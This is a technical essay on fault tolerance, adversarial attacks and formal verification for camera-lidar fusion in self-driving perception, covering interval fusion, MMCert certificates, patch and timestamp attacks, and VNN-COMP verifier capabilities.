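A system that runs a separate detector for each of two sensors can protect against missed objects or false ones when one sensor is corrupted, but not both. If the system reports everything that either detector finds, the corrupted sensor can't hide an object that the intact sensor's detector finds, but it can add any number of false objects. Reporting only what both detectors find prevents this, but lets the corrupted sensor hide real objects.

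Two sensors are too few for a majority vote to correct a corrupted one. With three, the vote is correct if at most one sensor is corrupted and each intact sensor gives the right answer on its own. According to *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021), when an attacker controls up to q of N measurements, the true value can be recovered exactly when 2q < N. This condition fails for two sensors with one corrupted (N = 2, q = 1).

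**The system must answer.** A system that abstains whenever its two detectors disagree never gives a wrong answer if the intact sensor's detector is right. But an attacker who controls one sensor can make the system abstain all the time. A car would then have to slow down or stop, which can be dangerous on a motorway.

The system does not know which sensor failed unless that sensor reports its own failure. If the lidar does, the system can switch to the camera, but the guarantee is then only as good as the camera's detector.

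The argument assumes that the attacker can change the corrupted sensor's data without limit. If the attacker can change only a few pixels, they can't turn the image of scene B into the image of scene A, and the contradiction no longer arises.

### Interval fusion with three sensors

Methods for combining faulty sensors long predate neural networks that fuse images and point clouds. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, Marzullo (1990) treats each sensor's measurement as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor works. With n sensors and at most f failures, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The algorithm returns the range between the smallest and largest values that meet this condition.

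Suppose the car ahead is 20.8 m away. The camera gives a distance of 18 to 23 m, the radar 20.5 to 22 m and the lidar 20 to 21 m. With f = 1, the result must run from the smallest to the largest distance that at least two intervals contain, which is 20 to 22 m. The table shows what happens when the lidar is wrong. Its last column uses a later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, explained below.

| Lidar interval (m) | Marzullo's result (m) | Later rule (m) |
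|---|---|---|
| 20 to 21 (correct) | 20 to 22 | 20 to 22 |
| 40 to 41 | 20.5 to 22 | 20.5 to 23 |
| 22.5 to 23.5 | 20.5 to 23 | 20.5 to 23 |
| 23 to 24 | 20.5 to 23 | 20.5 to 23 |
| 23.01 to 24.01 | 20.5 to 22 | 20.5 to 23 |

Every result contains the true distance. An obviously wrong lidar interval of 40 to 41 m does little damage because it overlaps neither of the other intervals. It also doesn't overlap the final result, which proves that the lidar is faulty. A lidar interval of 22.5 to 23.5 m does more harm because it overlaps the camera's, and checking for overlap with the final result doesn't detect the fault.

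Marzullo proved that if fewer than half of the sensors fail, the fused interval is no wider than the (2f + 1)-th narrowest sensor interval, where f is the number of failures. With three sensors and one failure, that is the widest of the three, so the bound is weak if the faulty sensor reports a very wide interval. The fused interval is guaranteed to be no wider than some correct sensor's interval only if fewer than a third of the sensors fail, so tolerating one failure requires at least four sensors. In simulations with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that the algorithm performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty.

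If one of two sensors may fail, the true value is only guaranteed to lie in at least one of their intervals. If the camera gives 18 to 23 m and the lidar 40 to 41 m, the fused result is 18 to 41 m. This range contains the true distance, but an attacker can make it arbitrarily wide. A system that can detect every failure can tolerate up to n − 1 failures among n sensors.

The last two rows of the table show a weakness of Marzullo's rule. When the lidar interval moves by 1 cm, the upper end of the result jumps by a metre. *How to reconcile fault-tolerant interval intersection with the Lipschitz condition* presents Schmid and Schossmaier's rule, which avoids such jumps and has the same worst-case performance. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) describes this rule as taking the (f + 1)-th largest lower end and the (f + 1)-th smallest upper end. Each end of the result then moves no further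 than the sensors' intervals do, although the result is sometimes wider than Marzullo's, as in the second row.

*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) later applied similar counting to deliberate attacks. If up to q of N sensors may be attacked, it compares all groups of N − q sensors and looks for the group whose measurements lie closest to their own average. When N is larger than 2q, every group contains at least one intact sensor, so a group's measurements can't agree closely on a value far from the truth. With two sensors and one attacked, each group is a single sensor whose measurement equals its own average, so the comparison can't show which sensor was attacked.

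A learned fusion network has none of these guarantees, even with a third sensor. Marzullo's rule gives each sensor one vote, however extreme its measurement, whereas a typical fusion layer adds weighted features from each sensor. Suppose a network reports a pedestrian when 0.5c + 0.5l is positive, where c comes from the camera and l from the lidar. If c = 4 and a corrupted lidar produces l = −10, the sum is −3 and the network misses the pedestrian. The corrupted lidar could also outweigh a radar feature added to this sum.

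Applying Marzullo's rule to the outputs of separate detectors instead would require each detector to output an interval that provably contains the true distance whenever its sensor works, but ordinary detectors output only an estimate. The failures would also have to be independent, and heavy snow can affect the camera and the lidar at once.

### MMCert and the number of changed pixels

*MMCert*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, assumes that an attacker can change only a limited number of elements in each input. Like PointGuard, it votes over random subsets, but it samples the two inputs independently, drawing k₁ elements from the first and k₂ from the second.

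Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of elements in the two inputs, and let r₁ and r₂ be the numbers that an attacker may modify. The share of draws that contain no modified element is

**Q = C(n₁ − r₁, k₁)/C(n₁, k₁) · C(n₂ − r₂, k₂)/C(n₂, k₂).**

The two factors multiply because the draws are independent. As with replaced points in PointGuard, the certificate holds if 1 − Q is at most (pA − pB)/2, apart from tiny rounding terms. Wang and colleagues also give versions for added and deleted elements.

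An element can in principle be a 3D point, but the driving experiment paired a colour image with a depth image rather than a raw point cloud. The depth image stores one distance per pixel and has the same 375 × 1,242 pixels as the colour image. The task was road segmentation, which means labelling each pixel as free road or not. Wang and colleagues split 289 labelled scenes from the KITTI Road dataset into 231 for training and 58 for testing. Each draw kept 9,000 colour pixels (about 1.9%) and 1,000 depth pixels (about 0.2%). They trained the base network on similarly sparse images and used 100 draws per scene. A statistical correction keeps the chance of any false pixel certificate in a scene at 0.1% or less.

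Wang and colleagues report the road results only as curves, which show higher certified pixel accuracy, F-score and IoU for MMCert than for randomized ablation, an earlier method that draws 10,000 pixels from both images together. In a separate experiment on recognising emotions from video and sound, MMCert certified correct answers for more than 40% of test clips when an attacker could modify eight frames in each input, while randomized ablation certified none.

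According to the formula, the certified changes on the road are small. If an attacker changes equally many pixels in both images, no certificate can cover more than 31 pixels in each, even if every possible draw gives the same label. With 100 draws and the correction for 465,750 pixels, standard confidence bounds lower this to 17, or about 0.004% of each image. If only one image changes, the limit is 174 depth pixels or 19 colour pixels, which is less than a 5 × 5 patch.

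It is also unclear how many lidar points 174 depth pixels represent. If software filled in the whole depth image from 20,000 lidar points, each point would determine about 23 pixels on average, so the limit would correspond to about seven points. The limit for an attack on the raw scan needs a separate calculation, which depends on how the software fills the gaps.

MMCert's advantage over randomized ablation comes partly from choosing k₁ and k₂ separately. If four times as many depth pixels as colour pixels may change, the formula allows up to 24 changed colour pixels for MMCert and 12 for randomized ablation, assuming unanimous votes. If equal numbers may change, the limits are almost the same, at 31 for MMCert and 32 for randomized ablation, so MMCert's lead there must come from better predictions on the sparse images. Wang and colleagues point out that randomized ablation keeps a varying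 number of pixels from each image, which makes its inputs less consistent.

If an attacker controls a whole sensor, every draw contains modified elements, so Q is zero and MMCert certifies nothing.

### Attacks through the camera

Experiments on ordinary fusion networks show that an intact second sensor often fails to prevent errors. Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-lidar detectors by changing only the images. They simulated a printed patch on a vehicle or pedestrian and adjusted its pattern to lower that object's detection score. The score fell on average from 0.728 to 0.156, although the lidar still measured the object normally. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

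A patch on the road disrupted the detection of objects throughout the scene, but only for two of the six detectors. Mean average precision (mAP), which reflects both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 82.4% to 35.3% for one version of BEVFusion and from 88.6% to 55.3% for another, BEVFusion-MIT. The other four detectors stayed within about one percentage point of their normal mAP or improved slightly. Cheng and colleagues found that these four were sensitive mainly to the parts of the image that showed objects, whereas both versions of BEVFusion were sensitive across the whole image.

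They also inserted photographs of real pedestrians with a printed patch into 30 recorded frames, leaving the lidar data unchanged. The average score for the pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This tests the camera more realistically, but the lidar points came from different pedestrians in similar positions.

### Losing the lidar

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested seven standard fusion detectors with all of one sensor's data removed. They used nuScenes-R, a benchmark that simulates sensor failures on nuScenes driving data. The detectors reached 67% to 71% mAP with both sensors, 56% to 62% without cameras, and at most 0.1% without lidar.

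A camera-only detector in the same study reached 32.6%, so the images contained enough information for the fusion networks to do much better. The fusion networks had become so dependent on lidar that they couldn't use the remaining images.

A misleading camera image can also do more damage than a missing one. BEVFusion-MIT lost 16% of its mAP when Zhang, Wang and Zuo removed all the images, and 38% when Cheng and colleagues attacked it with a road patch. The two studies used different scenes, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

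### When the sensors show different moments

Fusion software normally uses timestamps to pair each image with a lidar scan. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who forge these timestamps so that the network combines a current image with an old scan. Both are genuine, but they show different scenes, like the mixed input in the impossibility proof.

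| Change | MVX-Net, cars | BEVFusion, cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Lidar one frame late | 9.7% | 30.5% |
| Both one frame late | about 10% | 9.6% |

The table gives average precision for cars, measured on KITTI for MVX-Net and on nuScenes for BEVFusion. Delaying only the camera hardly affected MVX-Net and lowered BEVFusion's result by 7.4%.

Part of the drop would also occur without fusion. KITTI's lidar records about ten frames per second, so a car with a relative speed of 15 m/s moves 1.5 m between frames. If the car is 4.5 m long and moves lengthwise, its old and new boxes have an IoU of only 0.5, while KITTI requires 0.7. Even a perfect lidar-only detector would therefore fail on this car if given a scan one frame old. The experiment does show that, with fusion, the current image did little to correct the position.

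Tracking, which follows each object from frame to frame, gave the opposite result. A camera delay of three frames reduced the tracking accuracy for cars by 73%. Delaying both sensors by five frames each reduced it by only 1.4%, whereas random delays reduced it by 60.5%. Which sensor matters more therefore depends on the task as well as the network.

In a driving simulator, old lidar scans caused the car to miss an oncoming truck and, in another run, to brake for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues didn't test a physical car, and the attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network. They also trained a detector to flag mismatched images and scans. It separated attacked from normal data well when the delay was constant but less well when it was random. Even a perfect detector would show only that the sensors disagree, so the system could abstain but couldn't tell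 which sensor was correct.

### Training for missing sensors

The most common response to these failures is to remove one sensor's data at random during training. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) also lists redesigned networks that accept missing inputs and networks that switch between specialised parts. Many systems combine these approaches. Zhang, Wang and Zuo's Grace-BEV first trains a camera pathway that doesn't use lidar. It then learns to mix this pathway with one that uses lidar, on training data in which a quarter of the samples lack lidar and another quarter lack images.

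| Detector | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| BEVFusion-MIT, trained with missing sensors | 56.1% | 12.1% | 44.1% |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3% | 32.8% | 63.6% |
| UniBEV | 63.2% | 33.5% | 57.1% |
| CMT | 69.7% | 37.8% | 61.0% |
| MEFormer | 70.5% | 41.0% | 62.1% |

The last three are earlier designs for missing sensors, and all figures are mAP from Zhang, Wang and Zuo. In the second row, this kind of training lowers the result even when the cameras are missing. That may reflect a poor training run, because CMT uses the same proportions of missing data and does far better. In a separate test, *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that a detector trained with missing sensors kept 67.3% of its normal mAP without lidar and 85.2% without cameras.

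These gains depend on which failures the training includes. Zhang, Wang and Zuo found that Grace-BEV's mAP without lidar was 32.8% when its training included samples that lacked lidar, and 5.2% when it did not. They state that the learned mixing weight does not limit the lidar's influence. With no lidar data, the pathway that depends on lidar still had an average weight of 0.49. At the highest of five levels of simulated snow, which disturbs both sensors, none of the fusion detectors they tested exceeded 2.6% mAP, with or without Grace-BEV.

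*SARFusion* similarly criticizes existing methods, many of which focus on predefined corruptions or the loss of a whole sensor. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) instead tries to repair corrupted measurements from a sensor that still works. It doesn't reconstruct a missing sensor's data, so it covers a different failure from the one in the table.

Complete loss of lidar data is easy to check because an empty point cloud is a single input. Running a deterministic detector once on a recorded image and an empty cloud shows exactly what it would output in that scene without lidar. A lidar that produces false points can generate far too many different scans to check this way.

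## What blocks deterministic verification of fusion networks

As of October 2026, no deterministic certificate seems to exist for even a small network that takes both camera images and lidar data. Two searches of the preprint literature found none, though that is too few to rule one out. COMMIT and MMCert give only statistical guarantees.

Such a network might also appear in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists 25 scored benchmarks and describes 22. None of the 22 takes a point cloud as input or combines camera and lidar data. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026 in Lisbon, but the benchmarks and results are hard to find.

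### An image and a scan of the same scene

The simplest input set for a fusion network lets every pixel vary within an interval and every lidar point within a small cube, all independently. This suits sensor noise and attackers who can alter both sensors' data, but it doesn't represent changes to the scene itself well, because the image and point cloud in most pairs would then show different scenes.

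Suppose a car 1.5 m tall is between 10 m and 10.5 m away. With a focal length of 720 pixels, it appears between 108 and 103 pixels tall. A fusion network estimates the distance from this height and reports the car only if the lidar distance agrees to within 0.3 m. It reports the car in every real scene. But if the image and lidar inputs vary over independent intervals, the input set also includes an image of the car at 10 m paired with a scan of the car at 10.5 m, and the network reports nothing for that pair. Tighter bounds on the network's output can't help, because this counterexample is in the input set.

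A set of consistent pairs needs a shared parameter θ, such as the distance to the car:

**S = all pairs (x(θ), p(θ)) with θ between a and b,**

where x(θ) is the image and p(θ) the scan. COMMIT renders the scene at sampled values of θ and assumes the rest, but a deterministic proof needs a formula, or guaranteed bounds, for both sensors at every θ.

One of the 2025 benchmarks, MetaRoom, does this for a camera. Its designers compute images of a room from a very dense point cloud while the camera moves or turns slightly, and record the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier must then show that a network recognises the same object in every image within these bounds. The moves are only about 0.01 mm and the turns about 0.00025°. At a focal length of 720 pixels, such a turn shifts the image by 0.003 pixels. Larger moves would quickly make the set of images too big, because every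 pixel near an edge could switch between two surfaces independently of its neighbours.

### Controllers that read laser scans

Researchers have verified small lidar networks with a sensor model built into the proof. The networks steer a robot or a model car using a flat scan, which is a list of distances in fixed directions.

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, consider a robot that moves among obstacles with straight sides and never turns. Let u be the direction of a laser beam and let the wall it hits consist of all points z with a·z = b, where the vector a is perpendicular to the wall. From position p, the beam measures the distance

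**r = (b − a·p) / (a·u).**

Since a, b and u are fixed, r is linear in the robot's position. The formula changes only when the beam passes a corner and hits another wall. Sun and colleagues therefore draw a line from every corner backwards along every beam direction. These lines divide the floor into regions within which each beam always hits the same wall.

In Sun and colleagues' measurements, the number of regions grows roughly quadratically with the number of beams, although they describe the growth as exponential. With 12 corners, 8 beams give 137 regions and 298 beams give 142,487, which took 87 seconds to compute. Geometry also predicts quadratic growth, since L lines cut a plane into at most about L²/2 regions.

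Within a region, every step from the robot's position to the steering command is either linear or a ReLU, so a solver can analyse the whole calculation exactly. The solver tries combinations of active ReLUs and checks whether any position in the region produces them. A network with 32 ReLUs has 4.3 billion combinations, but only 11 occurred in the region tested. Finding all the combinations that occur in one region took 2.4 hours for a network with 702 ReLUs in one layer, and 3.5 hours for a network with only 62 ReLUs in three layers. The method then works out which regions the robot can reach from which others, and uses this to find a set of starting positions from which the robot provably never hits an obstacle.

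*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) allows the vehicle to turn. Its network steers a small racing car through a hallway with a right-angled bend. If a wall is at distance d and a beam meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the measured distance is d/cos φ, which is no longer linear. It is also very sensitive to the car's heading when the beam is nearly parallel to the wall. With d = 0.75 m, turning the car by 1° can lengthen an 80° beam from 4.32 m to 4.79 m, while a beam that meets the wall head-on changes by about 0.1 mm.

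The goal was to prove that a car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, from any start within a 20 cm range. This range was split into pieces of 0.5 cm or less, and each piece was verified separately.

| Beams | Result |
|---|---|
| 21 | 7 of 12 controllers verified |
| 41 | 1 of 2 controllers verified on 98 of 100 pieces; the other 2 pieces ran for 24 hours without finishing |
| 61 | Neither of 2 controllers verified |

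The lidar has 1,081 beams. For the 41-beam controller, each piece took 3.3 hours on average. Bounding the network took only about 5% of that time, and most of it went into the models of the car and lidar. When the car's position is uncertain, a beam may hit either of two walls, and the verifier must follow each combination separately, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of beams. A street would be harder still, because it has curved surfaces and a car's lidar measures about 100,000 points in three dimensions.

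Besides scale, verification is limited by how accurately the model represents the lidar. Ivanov and colleagues also drove the real car, ten times with each of the 21-beam controllers. With most reflective surfaces covered, about 90% of runs were safe. With the surfaces uncovered, two of the verified controllers hit a wall in 18 of 20 runs. A beam that bounces off a shiny surface makes the lidar report no obstacle in that direction, and the model didn't include this.

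This is a barrier in principle, because a proof about physical scenes is always a proof about a model of the sensors. Designers can extend the model to include a small error in every beam and some missing beams. Five missing beams near the bend were enough to reproduce the crashes in simulation. Verification with this larger model would correctly reject the controllers that crashed, but Ivanov and colleagues could not train a controller that withstood such faults.

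### A model for the camera

A camera image depends on colour, light and texture as well as geometry, so no formula like d/cos φ is available. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) gives the size and lack of structure of images as the reason few studies verify whole systems with camera input.

The most promising approach uses a second network to produce the images. In VNN-COMP's cGAN benchmark, a generator turns five numbers (the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values for the surroundings) into an image of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and another network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as one network with only five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The LinearizeNN benchmark does the same for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, using two numbers for the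 aircraft's position and heading and two for the environment.

A proof for a fusion network could use the same distance as input to an image generator and a geometric lidar model, so every pair of image and point cloud in the set would show the same scene. The guarantee would cover only images the generator can produce, but it would hold for every distance in the range.

Such a problem must also be written in a format that verifiers accept. Tools in the competition use a shared language, VNN-LIB, whose first version assumed a single network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version that accepts several networks, each with several inputs, and allows conditions that link them. One could declare the generator and the detector separately and require the generator's output to equal the detector's input. The language has no sine or cosine,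 so a rotation would have to be built into one of the networks. A 2025 power-grid benchmark already does this with its trigonometric formulas.

### Fetching image features for a lidar point

Many fusion networks have to find the part of the image that belongs to a lidar point. A point at sideways position X and forward distance Z appears in the image column

**u = f·X/Z + c,**

where f is the focal length in pixels and c is the middle column. The table shows how far the projection moves when f is 720.

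| Change | At 10 m | At 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Point shifts 2 cm sideways | 1.44 pixels | 0.29 pixels |
| Range error of 2 cm, sensors 30 cm apart | 0.04 pixels | 0.002 pixels |
| Calibration error of 0.1° | 1.26 pixels | 1.26 pixels |

A range error hardly matters, because the laser beam and the camera's line of sight are almost parallel. But a calibration error, where the software has a slightly wrong angle between the two sensors, matters at every distance.

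The projection is smooth and easy to bound, but the next step is harder. MVX-Net looks up the image network's features at the projected position and attaches them to the lidar point, and later layers group the points into voxels. Image networks usually shrink the image first. If each cell of the feature map covers 16 × 16 pixels and the software uses the cell that contains the projection, a shift of up to 1.44 pixels in each direction could make 33% of the points at 10 m take their features from a different cell. With a full-resolution feature map, this could happen to every point at that distance.

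Shifting a lidar point at the edge of a car can move its projection into a neighbouring image cell, which may show the road behind the car. The point's image features can then jump from "car" to "road", so a verifier would have to give the point a range of features that includes both. The shift can also move the point into another voxel, so the verifier would also have to account for uncertainty in how points are grouped.

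A calibration error shifts all the projected points together. If a car 1.8 m wide is 20 m away, it spans 65 pixels in the image, and a shift of 1.26 pixels projects about 2% of its points onto the background. For a pedestrian 0.5 m wide at 42 m, the same shift projects 15% of the points onto the background.

If only the calibration is uncertain, an exact proof can be possible because the output changes in jumps. The image features and point coordinates stay fixed, so the output changes only when some projection crosses a cell border. For an error of up to 0.1° either way about the vertical axis, with 20,000 points in view and cells 16 pixels wide, there are about 3,100 crossings. Running the later layers once between each pair of neighboring crossings would cover every angle in the range. At SECOND's speed of 20 runs per second, this would take less than three minutes. With errors about all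 three axes, however, the crossings could divide the range into as many as five billion cases.

Interpolation removes the jumps because the software mixes the features of the four nearest cells, using weights that change gradually as the projection moves. When cells are 16 pixels wide, a shift of 1.44 pixels changes a weight by at most about 0.09 in each direction. If the image can change too, both the weights and the features are uncertain, so the verifier needs bounds on their products, as it does for a T-Net. The lookup therefore doesn't prevent verification in principle, but looser bounds make the later layers harder to verify.

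CLOCs avoids the lookup because it combines finished detections. It compares each box from the image detector with each lidar box projected into the image, and a small network adjusts the lidar box's score using their IoU, both confidence scores and the lidar box's distance from the sensor. Shifting one of two identical boxes horizontally by 1.26 pixels lowers their IoU continuously from 1 to 0.96 for the car above, and to 0.74 for the pedestrian.

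For CLOCs, a verifier could certify robustness to calibration errors without analysing either detector. It would run each detector once, compute the possible range of each IoU, and bound only the small fusion network. Certifying robustness to changes in the image or scan would be much harder, because the verifier would have to analyse the detectors as well.

### Verifiers and their benchmarks

The lookup is a gather operation, which copies entries from an array at given positions. A scatter writes values to given positions, as PointPillars does when it builds its pseudo-image. If the positions are fixed, both operations are linear and a verifier can represent them exactly. Sparse convolution is also linear if the occupied voxels are fixed. For example, a submanifold convolution is equivalent to an ordinary convolution whose output is multiplied by 1 at occupied voxels and 0 elsewhere.

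This makes one kind of fusion certificate much easier to produce. If only the image may change, the lidar points, their projections and their voxels stay fixed. MVX-Net then consists of ordinary layers with fixed connections, and none of the jumps described above can occur. The certificate would cover small changes to the pixels. Cheng and colleagues' patches can change the pixels they cover by any amount, so a certificate against them would have to cover a much larger set of image changes. Researchers would need to convert the network and find enough computing power, but they wouldn't need a new theory.

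The descriptions of the seven tools in the 2025 competition don't mention gather, scatter or sparse convolution, though a tool may support operations that its description doesn't list. The winner, α,β-CROWN, handles convolutions, transformers and many nonlinear functions, and accepts general computation graphs. Another tool, nnenum, supports the linear layers in ONNX, the competition's standard file format for networks. Those layers should include some lookups with fixed positions.

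Positions that depend on uncertain inputs are harder to verify. A similar problem arose in a benchmark on database software, where the original system used one network to select which of several others to run. The benchmark proposal describes this switch as "inconvenient/unsupported" for verification and replaces the whole system with one large trained network. Selecting an image cell for each lidar point is the same kind of switch, repeated thousands of times. PyRAT, the third-place tool, has bounds for the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number. This is a useful start because software finds the right cell by rounding, but a verifier would still have to combine the rounded position with the lookup.

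Rounding can also weaken a deterministic guarantee. Roy and colleagues point out that many solvers treat networks as functions of exact real numbers, while computers run them with limited precision. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. In a network with lookups, a small rounding error can change which image cell the network reads, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the software in the car. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors, and VNN-LIB 2.0 requires users to state whether a solver may ignore them.

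Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs, so a deterministic certificate can be wrong even though it has no sampling error. Kaulen and colleagues counted seven results from NeuralSAT and CORA, two of the better tools, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The missing software is the easiest obstacle to remove. Anyone can propose a benchmark to VNN-COMP, and in 2025 one participating team's vote was enough for it to count. A benchmark using a small fusion network with fixed lookups would show which tools can already handle one.

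### How large a network can be

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the 2025 competition, VGG-16, has 138 million weights and classifies photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Some of its tasks change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values. The vision-transformer benchmark, by contrast, uses networks that were shrunk to at most 76,000 weights because transformers are so difficult to verify.

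The number of ReLUs that can switch between zero and positive matters more, since the leading tools handle hard cases by splitting on them. VGG-16's convolutions have about 13.5 million ReLUs for a 224 × 224 image. On a KITTI image, which has about nine times as many pixels, the same layers would have about 126 million. A fusion detector would also have lidar layers, and the PointPillars pseudo-image alone has 14 million values.

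The benchmark closest to a driving detector is a reduced version of the image detector YOLOv2, which takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid. The property to be verified requires at least one box to report the same object with enough confidence after the image changes. It doesn't cover false alarms or the later step that removes overlapping boxes. A KITTI image has 172 times as many pixels as one of these inputs, but COMMIT's images have only about twice as many. A small fusion detector for simulated scenes would therefore be a realistic next step, but a full-sized one is far off.

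Better training could help more than faster verifiers, as training with interval bound propagation did for PointNet. No one appears to have trained a fusion detector this way.

### Which fusion design is easiest to verify

Late fusion is the easiest because each detector can have its own proof, and the combining step receives only a few numbers per box.

| Design | Effect of a calibration error | Main difficulty when both inputs change |
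|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, such as CLOCs | Changes the overlap of finished boxes gradually | Voxels in the lidar detector and the selection of boxes |
| Image features attached to points, such as MVX-Net | Points fetch features from other image cells | Uncertain lookups followed by uncertain voxels |
| Shared ground map, such as BEVFusion | Image features land in other map cells | The network must also estimate how far away each image feature is |
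| Colour and depth images stacked together | Depth values land on other pixels before the network runs | Projection happens outside the proof |

Verifying a fusion network that stacks colour and depth images requires the least new software. MMCert's road-segmentation experiment used colour and depth images aligned pixel by pixel, and an ordinary convolutional network could take such a pair as one four-channel image. Existing verifiers could analyse a small network of this kind. But the certificate would treat the finished depth image as the input, so it wouldn't cover a lidar point that lands on the wrong pixel.

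CLOCs itself still cannot be verified against changes to the scan, because its lidar detector, SECOND, sorts points into voxels. A range image would avoid this problem. It is a table of measured distances with one row for each laser height and one column for each direction. A range error changes the number in an entry but never moves the measurement to another entry, so the output of a network with ordinary convolutions does not jump. The controllers in Sun et al. and Ivanov et al. already use a one-row version of this table.

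The most promising candidate is therefore a small image detector and a small range-image detector, joined by a simple rule for combining their boxes. Bounding the detectors separately reintroduces some impossible pairs, since each may reach its worst result at a different value of θ. Splitting the range of θ into narrow pieces reduces this loss of precision, as it did for rotations of PointNet's input. However, late fusion often performs worse, so manufacturers may not want to use the design that is easiest to verify.
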